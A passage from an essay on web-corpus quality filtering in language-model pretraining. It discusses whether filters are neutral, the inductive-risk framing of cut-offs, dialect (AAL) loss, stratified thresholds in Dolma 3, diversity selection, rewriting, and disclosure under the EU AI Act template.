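One of the best arguments against neutrality comes from engineers. The BETR paper starts from the premise that "every data selection method inherently has a target" and asks how anyone could rank a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article without one. When developers revise a filter to raise benchmark scores, the benchmarks become its target, even if nobody says so. The paper seeks higher scores and does not object to filtering. Its premise shows that a ranking needs a goal, but not that any particular goal is bad.

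Gururangan and colleagues make a more ambitious argument, based on language ideology. They argue that developers who keep only pages resembling the usual reference texts treat some people's ways of writing as more valuable, whether or not the developers believe this themselves. People write differently depending on region, class and education, and some groups write far more of the reference texts than others. In 2016, 71 per cent of Reddit users were men and 59 per cent were aged 18 to 29. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37 per cent of the American population but 17 per cent of newsroom staff.

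Using a different reference set would not make quality filtering neutral. Even historical archives have tended to preserve the words of colonisers over those of the people they colonised, and Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose.

The weakest step in the argument from language ideology is inferring whose writing will score well from who wrote the reference texts. A classifier learns whatever separates the reference texts from the rest of the web, which is often subject matter. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) states that a Wikipedia standard will mainly preserve Standard American English, written in the third person in a neutral, semi-formal register. This is plausible for register, but the test by Deas and colleagues points the other way for dialect. Two classifiers based on Wikipedia gave supposed AAL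 texts higher average scores, although many of those texts were probably not AAL. The argument is a good reason to look for bias, but it is not enough to predict which groups a filter will affect.

The word "quality" is itself a problem, because calling a page "high quality" might describe its resemblance to Wikipedia but also sounds like approval. In this way it resembles what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone open-minded, for example, describes how they respond to new evidence and also praises them. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) draws on this idea in comparing AI benchmarks with IQ tests.

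Developers can try to remove the praise implied by "quality" by defining the term technically, as Hugging Face did when it defined low-quality text as text that lowers a model's performance. Some intelligence researchers similarly replaced the disputed word "intelligence" with *g*, a statistical factor that accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that researchers who use *g* must still decide which narrower abilities to test and how much each one matters. A benchmark-based definition of quality has the same limit, because it moves the value judgment from the choice of pages to the choice of tests.

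They also warn that benchmarks and models can reinforce each other. Deas and colleagues suspect this has happened with AAL. Developers choose training text by its effect on tests drawn from sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain AAL. These tests cannot directly measure the loss of AAL, so developers have little incentive to keep it in the training text.

### Whether a useful filter is a neutral one

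If a filter is useful for a stated goal, people who share that goal are justified in using it, but the choice is still not neutral. Someone who wants a model to understand personal writing, for example, can accept all of DCLM's measurements and still reject its filter.

Some choices hardly depend on the goal, however. Nearly every purpose gives developers a reason to remove blank pages, so that choice is effectively neutral. DCLM's filter also raises the average test score across a wide range of weightings, but the size of the gain depends on how much the academic tests count. In the ten-test comparison with 7-billion-parameter models, the filter raised scores on the four science and academic tests by an average of 4.1 points and lowered the other six by an average of 0.2. If all ten tests count equally, the academic tests have 40 per cent of the weight and the average gain is 1.5 points.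 If they had 10 per cent of the weight, the gain would be 0.2 points, and it would vanish at about 5 per cent.

People who weight these ten tests quite differently should therefore still prefer DCLM's filter to no classifier. But this agreement covers only what the tests measure. None of them measures understanding of AAL, so it doesn't count towards the average however the tests are weighted.

Whether a page is worth keeping can depend on the model's size as well as its purpose. Even web pages with their words in random order eventually improved one of the larger models that Mohri and colleagues trained.

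The arguments about general ability and later adjustment are predictions about how much harm filtering does. If a model understands AAL well despite having seen very little of it, or if later training can easily fill the gap, filtering does little harm to AAL speakers. That would be a good reason to accept a filter, even though someone still chose which kind of text it favors.

### The costs of two kinds of error

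The philosopher of science Richard Rudner made a related argument about thresholds in 1953. He argued that since no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) quotes this argument before disputing it, and discusses an example with polio vaccine and ball bearings for roller skates. If tests make it equally probable that a batch of each is sound, it could be reasonable to accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a bad vaccine would do far more damage.

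Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applies the idea to earlier stages of research, including decisions about which data to keep. One of Douglas's examples is a 1978 study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists evaluated its liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours. In the last evaluation, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Counting every doubtful slide as harmless might lead regulators to protect the public too little, while industry might have to pay for unnecessary rules if all of them were counted as cancerous.

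Pages near a filter's cut-off are like the doubtful slides. A developer can wrongly keep a page that does not help the model or wrongly drop one that would have helped. Let *p* be the probability that a page would help, *K* the cost of keeping a useless page, and *D* the cost of dropping a useful one. Keeping the page has the lower expected cost when

p × D > (1 − p) × K

or, rearranged, when

p > K / (K + D)

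If keeping a useless page does as much harm as dropping a useful one, the developer should keep pages that are more likely than not to help. If dropping a useful page does nine times as much harm, the cut-off falls to a 0.1 probability of helping. The harm from keeping a useless page, *K*, includes wasted computation and any damage to the model. The harm from dropping a useful page, *D*, includes whatever the model fails to learn, which is probably more for a good page in a scarce dialect than for another explanation of photosynthesis. The developer cannot determine *D* from the page's text, because it depends on who will use the model and what they need.

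Real filters do not follow this rule closely. The scores from DCLM's and GPT-3's classifiers measure resemblance to a reference set, not *p*. Some developers, including RedPajama's, set the cut-off to reach a certain corpus size. Such a cut-off still trades one kind of error for the other, even if nobody weighed the two. Douglas notes that scientists often choose thresholds for statistical significance in a similar way, by following the custom of their field or their software.

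Making the test more accurate can reduce both errors at once. The line-by-line filter in *FinerWeb-10BT* is an attempt at this, since it can delete a page's menu and keep the recipe underneath. A more accurate test leaves fewer doubtful cases, but somebody still has to decide what to do with them.

Jeffrey argues, against Rudner, that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should state how probable each one is and leave the decisions to others, because how serious a mistake is depends on the use. The same vaccine, for example, might be meant for children or for pet monkeys. Makers of a corpus can do something similar by publishing scores instead of discarding pages. RedPajama-V2 includes precomputed filtering measures so that its users can make their own cuts. Whoever trains the model must still decide which pages to keep and which to drop. Scores from a classifier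 also depend on somebody's choice of reference set.

The argument from inductive risk remains disputed as an account of science. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that its supporters have not refuted Jeffrey's objection or Isaac Levi's, which is that the argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that science can set its standards of evidence without social values, and that using them would encourage wishful thinking.

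These objections do little to show that filtering is neutral, because discarding a page is an action, and even these critics would allow the decision to use a filter to depend on values. The objections do give researchers good reason to set aside what they would like to be true when they test whether a filter raises MMLU scores, which is a question of fact.

A few works apply inductive risk to machine learning. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) finds value judgments in decisions about how large and inclusive a training set should be and which errors matter most. It concedes that applying an argument about scientific inference to algorithms takes some imagination. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to conclusions drawn from test scores. Its example is a research challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If policymakers wrongly concluded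 that such outcomes are hard to predict, they might miss chances to help people, while the opposite mistake could lead them to waste money on algorithms that do not work. A developer who concludes from standard benchmarks that a filter did no harm also takes a risk, and a mistake would harm the people whose language the benchmarks left out.

### Group differences that nobody intended

GPT-3's classifier had no information about writers' incomes or home towns, and there is no sign that OpenAI wanted to give rural students lower scores. Gururangan and colleagues call the result an unintended consequence. An unintended effect is not in itself a value judgment, because nobody chose it.

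Douglas's discussion of blinding helps show when a filter's uneven errors become a choice. If pathologists do not know which rats received dioxin, their mistakes may fall equally on both groups and largely cancel out in the comparison. But if the doubtful slides come mainly from the dosed rats, the mistakes will push the result in a predictable direction, and the pathologists have to take this into account. A text filter is similarly blind to the writer, but its mistakes can still be concentrated in one group's pages. Once an audit has revealed this, developers who keep the filter are choosing to accept the difference, perhaps for good reasons.

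A difference that developers knowingly accept may still be fair. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 pages each, of which 500 from A and 200 from B are useful and the rest are spam. A filter that removes all the spam and a tenth of each group's useful pages keeps 45% of A's pages and only 18% of B's, but a useful page has the same chance of being kept in either group. A second filter keeps 450 useful pages from A and only 100 from B, so it drops a tenth of A's useful pages and half of B's. Writers in group B have a much stronger complaint against the second filter.

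The audits compared average scores and overall retention rates, which cannot distinguish these two cases. The problem is especially serious for AAL, because the detector flagged many lists of search terms as well as real dialect. The evidence that any particular filter is unfair is therefore weaker than the argument that every filter depends on values. Better evidence would require people to agree on a purpose and then judge which of each group's pages are useful for it.

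### When inclusion does harm

*AboutMe* points out that removal is "not always a negative outcome", because writers may not have consented to the use of their work or may hold copyright in it. Someone who posted a diary for a few friends may be relieved that a filter dropped it. Gururangan and colleagues had not asked the student journalists, who were minors, for permission to collect their articles, so they used the articles only to test the filter and did not release the text.

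Including more dialect can also hurt the people who speak it. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAL without its speakers' consent and involvement could endanger their privacy and misrepresent how they talk. A model that learned the dialect from the machine-generated text, song lyrics and advertisers' imitations in C4 might reply to an AAL speaker with a caricature.

These are good reasons not to treat every removal as a harm, but they do little to justify quality filters. A quality score does not show whether the writer gave permission or whether the dialect is authentic, so a filter can keep an essay despite its author's objection and drop one whose author would have been pleased to have it included. Removal also does not protect a group from the finished model, because other people's descriptions of the group can stay in the corpus and its members may still have to use services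 built on the model.

Consent and fair representation can also conflict. To balance a corpus by writers' backgrounds, developers would need personal information about the writers. Gururangan and colleagues warn that gathering it on a large scale would involve invasive surveillance.

There is no neutral way to remove caricatures either. The three AAL speakers who judged texts for Deas and colleagues largely agreed on which ones a native speaker had probably written, but they agreed on which were stereotypical no more often than chance would predict. Deas and colleagues recommend involving AAL speakers in choosing sources, especially for models meant for medicine or law, where these speakers already face unequal treatment. AAL speakers could then help decide whether it is worse to lose some authentic writing or to keep some caricatures.

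## Separate thresholds for different kinds of text

Developers can change which pages a quality filter keeps, without changing the scores, by using a stratified threshold, which sets a separate cut-off for each group of documents. To be kept, a gardener's blog post about blackened tomatoes then has to outscore only other blog posts, rather than encyclopedia articles and textbooks as it would under a single cut-off.

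### What a separate cut-off costs

A program labels every page by topic, format, language or source. The filter scores all the pages, but the program ranks each page only against others with the same label. It then keeps the top-scoring pages in each group, up to a set share. If that share is the same for every group, the filtered corpus has the same mix of groups as the unfiltered pool.

In the earlier example, group A has 950,000 pages, group B has 50,000, and B's average score is 0.3 lower. If the filter keeps the top 10 per cent of each group, the cut-off is 1.28 for A and 0.98 for B. The filtered corpus then has 95,000 pages from A and 5,000 from B, so B stays at 5 per cent. A single cut-off of 1.27 would also keep 100,000 pages, but only about 2,900 from B. Compared with that, separate cut-offs replace about 2,100 of A's pages with the same number of B's.

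Whether that is a loss depends on what the score measures. Suppose it measures usefulness equally well in both groups. The pages that A loses have an average score of about 1.28, and the pages that B gains average about 1.12. Each exchange lowers the score by about 0.16 on average, but only 2 per cent of the corpus changes, so the corpus average falls from 1.743 to 1.740. Suppose instead that the two groups' pages are equally useful, but the filter scores B's pages 0.3 too low because of their style. The pages that B gains should then score about 1.42, and the exchange raises the average usefulness of the corpus by 0.003.

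A benchmark is unlikely to detect a change that small in either direction. The difference for B is large, because the single cut-off discards 42 per cent of the B pages that a separate one would keep. Protecting a small group with slightly low scores therefore loses little, but the loss grows quickly as the gap in scores widens. If B's average were a full standard deviation below A's, and the score did measure usefulness, the loss would be about eight times as large.

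Separate cut-offs can also keep the right number of pages from each group but select unrepresentative ones. If the score mainly measures resemblance to A, the top tenth of B will be the pages least like the rest of B. A group of blog posts in African American Language (AAL) might keep its share of the corpus but lose most of the posts with distinctive AAL grammar.

### An explicit mix of topics and formats

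Developers need labels for billions of pages to set separate cut-offs. Wettig and colleagues built a labeling tool, WebOrganizer, which supplied the 24 topics and 24 formats in their study of what filters keep. They drafted the categories from existing web directories, had Llama 3.1 apply them to sample pages, and merged or redefined categories that the model confused. They then trained a much smaller model to copy Llama's labels. Topic and format were nearly independent, so knowing that a page is about health doesn't help much in predicting whether it is a tutorial or a comment section.

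A filter with one cut-off also sets each group's share of the corpus, without anyone choosing it. This is how FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's filters came to favour politics and health. Wettig and colleagues tested the effect of choosing the shares deliberately. For topics, they trained 512 very small models, each on a different mix, and fitted a regression to predict a model's MMLU and HellaSwag performance from its mix. They searched for the mix with the best predicted performance, did the same for formats, and multiplied the topic shares by the format shares. If health gets 10 per cent of the corpus and tutorials get 20 per cent, for example, health tutorials get 2 per cent. The quality filter then fills each group's quota with its highest-scoring pages, so the cut-off differs from group to group.

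The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 29 billion tokens. The average covers nine tests.

| How the pages were chosen | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.3 | 57.5 | 71.3 | 51.6 |
| At random within the chosen mix | 32.7 | 60.1 | 73.4 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 69.9 | 54.2 |
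| FineWeb-Edu's filter within the mix | 34.2 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 56.2 |
| DCLM's filter | 33.4 | 59.0 | 70.5 | 55.1 |
| DCLM's filter within the mix | 33.8 | 63.1 | 74.3 | 56.1 |

The mix raised both filters' average scores, mostly through gains on tests of everyday knowledge. On HellaSwag, FineWeb-Edu's filter alone did worse than random selection, but with the mix it did clearly better, and its MMLU score didn't fall noticeably. Quality scores were still useful within the groups. With the same mix, the filters' top pages gave averages about 1.5 points higher than random pages.

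The experiment supports separate cut-offs, but it doesn't test equal shares. Wettig and colleagues tuned the mix to MMLU and HellaSwag. The best mix for MMLU had far more science and academic writing, while the best one for HellaSwag had more text about hobbies and fashion and many more tutorials. A gain on HellaSwag therefore comes partly from tuning the mix to it. The gain on PIQA is better evidence because the mix wasn't tuned to that benchmark.

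Labels affect what a filtered corpus contains only if developers use them to select pages. Negoiță and colleagues labelled Romanian pages with WebOrganizer's categories but selected them by educational rating alone, keeping those rated 3.5 or higher. Their filtered corpus had a much smaller share of science than the English one and a larger share of finance and business. A separate cut-off within each topic would have preserved the topic shares of the unfiltered Romanian pages.

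### How Dolma 3 balances topic and quality

Dolma 3, Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, uses a separate cut-off for each topic in a pool of trillions of tokens. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers sorted 9.7 billion web pages into WebOrganizer's 24 topics. They scored the pages with a classifier similar to DCLM's, whose reference set also included conversations with AI chatbots. They then divided each topic into 20 equal tiers by score, which gave 480 groups, and dropped the bottom 40 per cent of every topic. A page about cooking could therefore be kept even if it scored lower than many discarded pages about physics.

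The developers also repeated the better pages, up to a limit of seven copies on average in the top tier. Let x be a page's rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The average number of copies is

f(x) = C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x above 0.4, and 0 otherwise

The developers chose C, p and λ separately for each topic so that it yielded the number of tokens they wanted. Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens and the target is 150 billion. The surviving 60 per cent then needs an average of 2.5 copies, with fewer for pages just above the cut and more for the best ones.

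They tested this with 1-billion-parameter models, measuring each model's error in predicting the answers to test questions, in bits per byte. On general questions, the error was 1.005 with topic targets alone, 1.022 with repetition by quality alone, and 0.993 with both. The combination also had the lowest error on mathematics and code. Repetition by quality did better than four simple cut-offs that kept between the top 5 and the top 50 per cent of pages.

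The topic targets came from a search much like WebOrganizer's, using dozens of small models and standard tests. The resulting mix contains far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. Compared with the web's natural mix, it made predictions worse on only 13 of 54 tasks. When the developers optimized for general questions, mathematics or code alone, the search produced a different mix each time. Dolma 3 compares a cooking page only with other cooking pages, but the tests determine how much cooking text it includes in total.

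The method also leaves personal writing at risk of removal, because the developers divided pages by topic and not by format. A rambling account of a failed sourdough loaf still has to pass the same cut-off as a clear recipe. Separate cut-offs also cannot recover the 85 per cent of the crawl that fixed rules and a language check removed before any page got a topic label. The language check alone removed 6.2 billion documents.

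### Three definitions of diversity

Some researchers avoid labels and look for pages that differ from one another. Their results depend on what they count as a difference.

Ma and colleagues treat each page's embedding as a direction in space. Their method, leverage score sampling, favours pages that point in directions the selected pages have hardly covered. The score of a page is

ℓ = Σ zᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

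where zᵢ measures how far the page points in direction i, σᵢ² is the share of the selected text that lies in that direction, and λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose there are only two directions, and 90 per cent of the selected text lies in one of them. A new page that points entirely in the common direction scores about 1.1, and one that points entirely in the rare direction scores about 10. The calculation is fast enough for large pools. It took 3 hours on one batch of Common Crawl pages, compared with 217 for DiSF, an earlier method with the same aim.

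Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, measure difference by what a page would teach. They run each page through a small language model and calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that page would adjust the model's settings. Two pages count as different if they would change the model in unrelated ways. The method then looks for the selection that maximises

α × ln Q + (1 − α) × ln V

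where Q is the average quality rating from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, V measures the spread of the gradients, and α sets the balance between them.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, start from quality ratings instead. A language model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5 on eleven criteria, including factual accuracy, depth, difficulty, and spelling and grammar. Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so averaging them counts the same qualities several times. Their method, ODiS, uses principal component analysis, which replaces related measurements with uncorrelated combinations of them. If depth and difficulty usually go together, one combination might be roughly their sum and another their difference. A deep but easy page would do badly on the sum and well on the difference. ODiS takes the top pages on each of four combinations.

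The next table gives each method's average benchmark score in per cent. The tests and models differ between studies, so only scores in the same row can be compared. The Spokes scores are for quality and diversity combined.

| Method and pool | Random pages | Quality selection alone | Diverse selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage scores, Common Crawl | 47.7 | 50.2 | 48.9 |
| Spokes, DCLM | 52.5 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
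| Spokes, FineWeb | 45.1 | 44.6 | 46.5 |
| ODiS, Nemotron-CC | 63.2 | 63.4 | about 66 |

Diverse selection beat random selection every time, but it did not always beat a quality filter. Ma and colleagues' method did worse than DCLM's filter on language tests, although it did better on code. In the FineWeb experiment, quality selection appears to do worse than random selection only because its score fell by almost 15 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, the averages are 43.0 for random pages, 44.1 for quality selection and 44.6 for quality and diversity combined, so the advantage of adding diversity is smaller than it looks in the table.

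These gains are not evidence that the selected pages contain more dialects or opinions. Embeddings often capture subject better than style. When Wettig and colleagues grouped pages by their embeddings, the groups matched topics much more closely than formats (0.46 against 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match). A column supporting higher welfare payments and one opposing them might therefore count as near-duplicates. Gradients could be more sensitive to dialect, since unfamiliar grammar should change a model in unusual ways, but garbled text might do the same. ODiS rates spelling and grammar, so it could directly penalize AAL.

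Using several filters at once is a simpler way to avoid depending on one standard. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, ranked pages with three classifiers and gave each page the best of its three ranks. A page unlike a textbook can then survive because it resembles a helpful forum answer. Classifiers often disagree. In one crawl, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's agreed on only 10 per cent of the pages that either rated highly. Combining three classifiers raised the share of text classed as high quality to 25 per cent, compared with 9 to 14 per cent for each one alone. Models trained on this larger set averaged 59.4 per cent on ten tests, about a point more than with any single classifier. However, all three classifiers give high scores to educational or explanatory text, so a diary may rank low on all of them.

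### Rewriting low-scoring pages

Developers can also rewrite a poor page instead of discarding it. Su and colleagues at NVIDIA took pages that all three classifiers had placed in roughly their bottom third and had a 12-billion-parameter language model rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. This turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion.

To test the result, they trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with the low-scoring pages in either original or rewritten form. Rewriting raised the average on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from science questions and from CommonsenseQA, where the score rose from 36.9 to 41.6. The MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1, and the researchers suggest the rewriting model may have introduced errors.

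Other kinds of rewriting have been less successful. The Olmo 3 developers tried five sets of synthetic text from the same project and used only one, a set of questions and answers about web pages. The other four did worse than natural text. Most of that material came from better pages, though, so the test does not show whether a poor page is worth rewriting.

Even an accurate rewrite replaces the writer's voice. The tomato post might become two sentences about watering and calcium, with no mention of Aunt Dee. A model trained on that version could still learn the cure, but not how an annoyed gardener describes the problem. Rewriting dialect can also change the facts. If the rewriting model turns "she be working" into "she is working", a statement that she works regularly becomes a statement that she is working now.

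Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewrites were accurate or faithful to the originals, and they warn that diversity may be lost. Benchmark scores cannot measure that loss. Researchers could count first-person pronouns and dialect features before and after rewriting, and ask speakers of the dialect whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. The published dataset includes both the original low-scoring pages and the rewrites, so developers can make these comparisons or train on both versions.

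### Choosing the groups and their shares

Separate thresholds work less well when pages are given the wrong topic label. To save computation, the Olmo 3 developers used a faster topic classifier than WebOrganizer's. Its labels matched a large language model's for 76 per cent of test pages, but for only 61 per cent of the pages it labelled "Social Life", where many diaries and personal stories might belong.

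Labels for dialect are much worse. Annotators found AAL in fewer than a quarter of the texts that one detector rated most likely to contain it. Ranking pages by quality within a group labelled this way could add to the problem. For example, a group might contain 1,000 pages labelled as AAL, of which 300 are AAL, 200 are magazine articles about rap in mainstream English, and 500 are lists of search terms. A quality filter would probably rank the lists last, which helps, but it might rank the articles first. If the filter kept only the top 100 pages, all of them could be magazine articles, and the corpus would still appear to have kept its AAL.

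Keeping an equal share of each group can also keep junk. If one group has 900 useful pages in 1,000 and another has 50, keeping the top tenth of each takes 100 pages from each group. Even with a perfect ranking, half of the pages kept from the second group would be useless. Equal shares would likewise keep pages from a group made up of advertisers' imitations and song lyrics, including the caricatures that AAL speakers might prefer to remove. Developers could avoid this by first removing pages that are bad by any standard and then applying equal shares to the rest, but they would need a test that does not mistake dialect for junk.

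Developers also have to decide which pages to group together. WebOrganizer puts recipes under tutorials, so a grandmother's recipe with a long family story is ranked against software guides unless the developers also separate pages by topic. Finer groups would make the ranking fairer, but WebOrganizer's 24 topics and 24 formats already make 576 combinations, and adding ten dialects would make 5,760. Many of these would contain too few pages for a ranking to mean much. Wettig and colleagues accept that theirs is one of many valid ways to divide the web.

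Choosing how much of each kind of text to include is harder still. Keeping the pool's proportions preserves whatever imbalance the web and the earlier filters produced. With a separate cut-off, pages labelled as AAL would have kept their very small share of FineWeb, 0.03 per cent, instead of almost disappearing from FineWeb-Edu. Including seven copies of every labelled page, the most that Dolma 3's developers allow on average for any tier, would raise the share to about 0.2 per cent. Reaching 1 per cent would require more than 30 copies of the same pages, many of them mislabelled, or new text from people who speak the dialect and agree to its use.

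## Documenting what filters remove

Developers need to know how much of a kind of writing their filter removes before they can protect it, but few published corpora come with that figure. Documentation mostly describes the text people can download, because it is meant to help them decide whether to use it. If diaries make up 1% of the pages in a corpus, they could have made up 1% of the original pool or 10%, and readers can't tell which without a record of what was removed.

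### Datasheets and the case of FineWeb

A datasheet is a standard form on which a dataset's makers record why they made it, where the data came from, how they processed it and what uses it suits. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, note that datasheets were developed for structured datasets built for particular tasks. Some entries fit web text poorly, such as information about its writers, which a crawl seldom includes. For web corpora, Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting where the pages came from, what the text contains and what the filters removed.

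Hugging Face's datasheet for FineWeb lists the processing steps, but the only effect of filtering it describes is that program code is probably scarce. The entry on bias is about the text that was kept. For example, it mentions that some toxic pages remain, that "man" is more common than other gender terms, and that some religious terms often appear near words about online dating. The datasheet has no entry for the dialects, registers or regions of the removed pages.

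A topic comparison published with the datasheet is more informative. It shows that the share of pages about personal life, family and leisure is 1.4 percentage points lower in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb. This difference is hard to interpret without the starting share. A fall from 1.5 to 0.1 per cent would nearly remove the topic, while a fall from 15 to 13.6 per cent would hardly matter.

Hugging Face also measured how well models trained on the two corpora predict various kinds of text. The table gives some of the perplexities, where lower is better.

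| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| White-aligned tweets | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| African American-aligned tweets | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The educational filter raised loss by 0.85 on the African American-aligned tweets and by 0.67 on the white-aligned ones, so most of the harm was common to both sets. The difference of 0.18 is a first, rough estimate of the extra harm to African American Language (AAL) that the proposed experiment on finished models would measure. It is rough because the two sets differ in subject as well as dialect.

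### Publishing the text before and after a filter

Outsiders can measure what a filter removed if they have the corpus from before and after filtering. Google released scripts for rebuilding C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues published three ready-made versions.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages with no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
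| Every filter except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Every filter | 365 million | 156 billion |

C4's word list removed 8 per cent of the documents that reached it but 21 per cent of the tokens. The pages it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those it kept, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. The other filters removed far more text, 86 per cent of the tokens in the unfiltered version. However, Dodge and colleagues examined only the word list when they studied whose text C4 excludes.

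Penedo and colleagues released the unfiltered version of FineWeb2 so that others could try different filters. The Hugging Face repository, *fineweb-2*, also has separate folders of removed pages. A user's question about the French folder, LeMoussel's *Clarification on data deletion rules*, indicates that these pages are labeled with the reason for their removal, such as too many repeated six-word phrases.

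RedPajama-V2 leaves most of the filtering to its users. Penedo and colleagues count more than 40 quality annotations in the corpus, which anyone can use to calculate how many pages a given filter would remove. However, the annotations don't cover what the CCNet pipeline had already removed. Filtering rules published without thresholds are less useful. Albalak and colleagues give the example of ROOTS, a multilingual corpus whose makers described eight filters in detail but not the thresholds, so nobody can repeat the selection exactly.

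None of these releases identifies the writers, and the method used in *AboutMe* works only for websites with a page about their owner.

Some developers publish their full pipeline, as *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) reports for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland. The paper describes a search engine for part of the Apertus training data. Users of such a search engine could count how often "she be working" appears in the training text. To find out how much a filter removed, they would have to run the same search on the unfiltered text.

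### What the European template requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a summary of each model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must fill in. One of its stated aims is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data.

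The form requires little information that would reveal a quality filter's effects. Developers describe the pre-processed data and choose one of three size ranges, the largest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". A developer who cut 100 trillion tokens to 15 trillion would tick the same box as one who cut them to 90 trillion. Developers need to describe regional or demographic characteristics of the whole corpus only where the information is relevant, readily available and practicable to provide. They do not have to give the exact mix of sources.

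The section on data processing covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content. It explicitly excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", which describes quality filtering well. The Commission explains that it wanted to keep developers' exact curation methods confidential.

When listing large public datasets on the form, a developer who used only part of one must indicate the "general approach" to selecting that part. This is the closest the form comes to a question about quality filters. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so the requirement seems to apply to anyone who filters it. One sentence would probably satisfy it, such as "we kept the pages that a classifier rated as educational".

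### What leading developers disclosed in 2026

The main developers' documents contain even less than that. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and names Common Crawl as a source. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, mentions quality filtering once, in a list of processing techniques. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions filtering and scoring only as ways to remove illegal content. Its system card for two other models, *Claude Fable 5*, adds that data cleaning included "deduplication and classification".

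None of the three summaries specifies a reference set, rating model, cut-off or retention rate, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether a company's filter resembles FineWeb-Edu's, DCLM's or neither.

Compliance with the template has improved since January 2026, when *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By December, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still seemed to lack one. It grades each summary on how useful it is to people trying to exercise their rights, with a D+ for OpenAI's and Anthropic's and an A+ for Apertus's.

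These grades measure how well a developer answered the template's questions, so a developer can get a good grade without disclosing its filters. Blankvoort and colleagues gave an image model from Bria AI an A for usefulness, partly because all its training data was licensed and the template requires little information about licensed data.

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement could make developers disclose missing details such as the websites they crawled, which none had listed when the lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Developers would still not have to report retention rates, because the template does not require them.

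### A specimen removal report

A more useful report would break down removals by group. The example table below uses invented figures for an imaginary filter that scores one billion English pages for educational value. The last column gives the share of pages with each label that are mislabeled.

| Label | Share of pool | Kept by loose cut | Kept by strict cut | Wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
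| All pages | 100% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Topic: science | 5% | 65% | 35% | 12% |
| Topic: entertainment | 12% | 18% | 3% | 15% |
| Register: explanation | 12% | 62% | 30% | 20% |
| Register: personal blog | 10% | 14% | 2% | 25% |
| Region: Southern Asia | 2% | 28% | 9% | 40% |
| Dialect: AAL | 0.1% | 6% | 0.5% | 70% |

The AAL row shows why the error rates matter. The detector labelled a million pages as AAL, but only 300,000 of them really are. The strict cut keeps 5,000 of the million. Suppose AAL speakers check a sample of those 5,000 and find that 90 per cent are mistakes, such as magazine articles about rap. Then only about 500 real AAL pages survive out of 300,000, or 0.17 per cent, a third of the rate in the table. In general,

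true retention = reported retention × (1 − error rate among kept pages) / (1 − error rate in the pool)

The report therefore needs two error rates for each label, one before filtering and one after. These rates still leave out the AAL that the detector failed to label. If one in 1,000 of the pages not labeled as AAL contains it, the detector has missed about a million pages, more than three times as many as it correctly found.

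A random sample of dropped pages would help show whether the filter removes junk or good writing. Suppose the developers want a model for the general public, and readers judge which pages would be useful for that. They find that 40 per cent of the dropped blog pages are useful, as are 25 per cent of the dropped explanations and 90 per cent of the kept pages of each kind. The strict cut then keeps about 4 per cent of the useful blog pages and 61 per cent of the useful explanations, so the filter treats the two registers very differently even among useful pages.

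The last part of the report gives test results at each cut, again invented.

| Test | No cut | Loose cut | Strict cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, correct answers | 31% | 34% | 36% |
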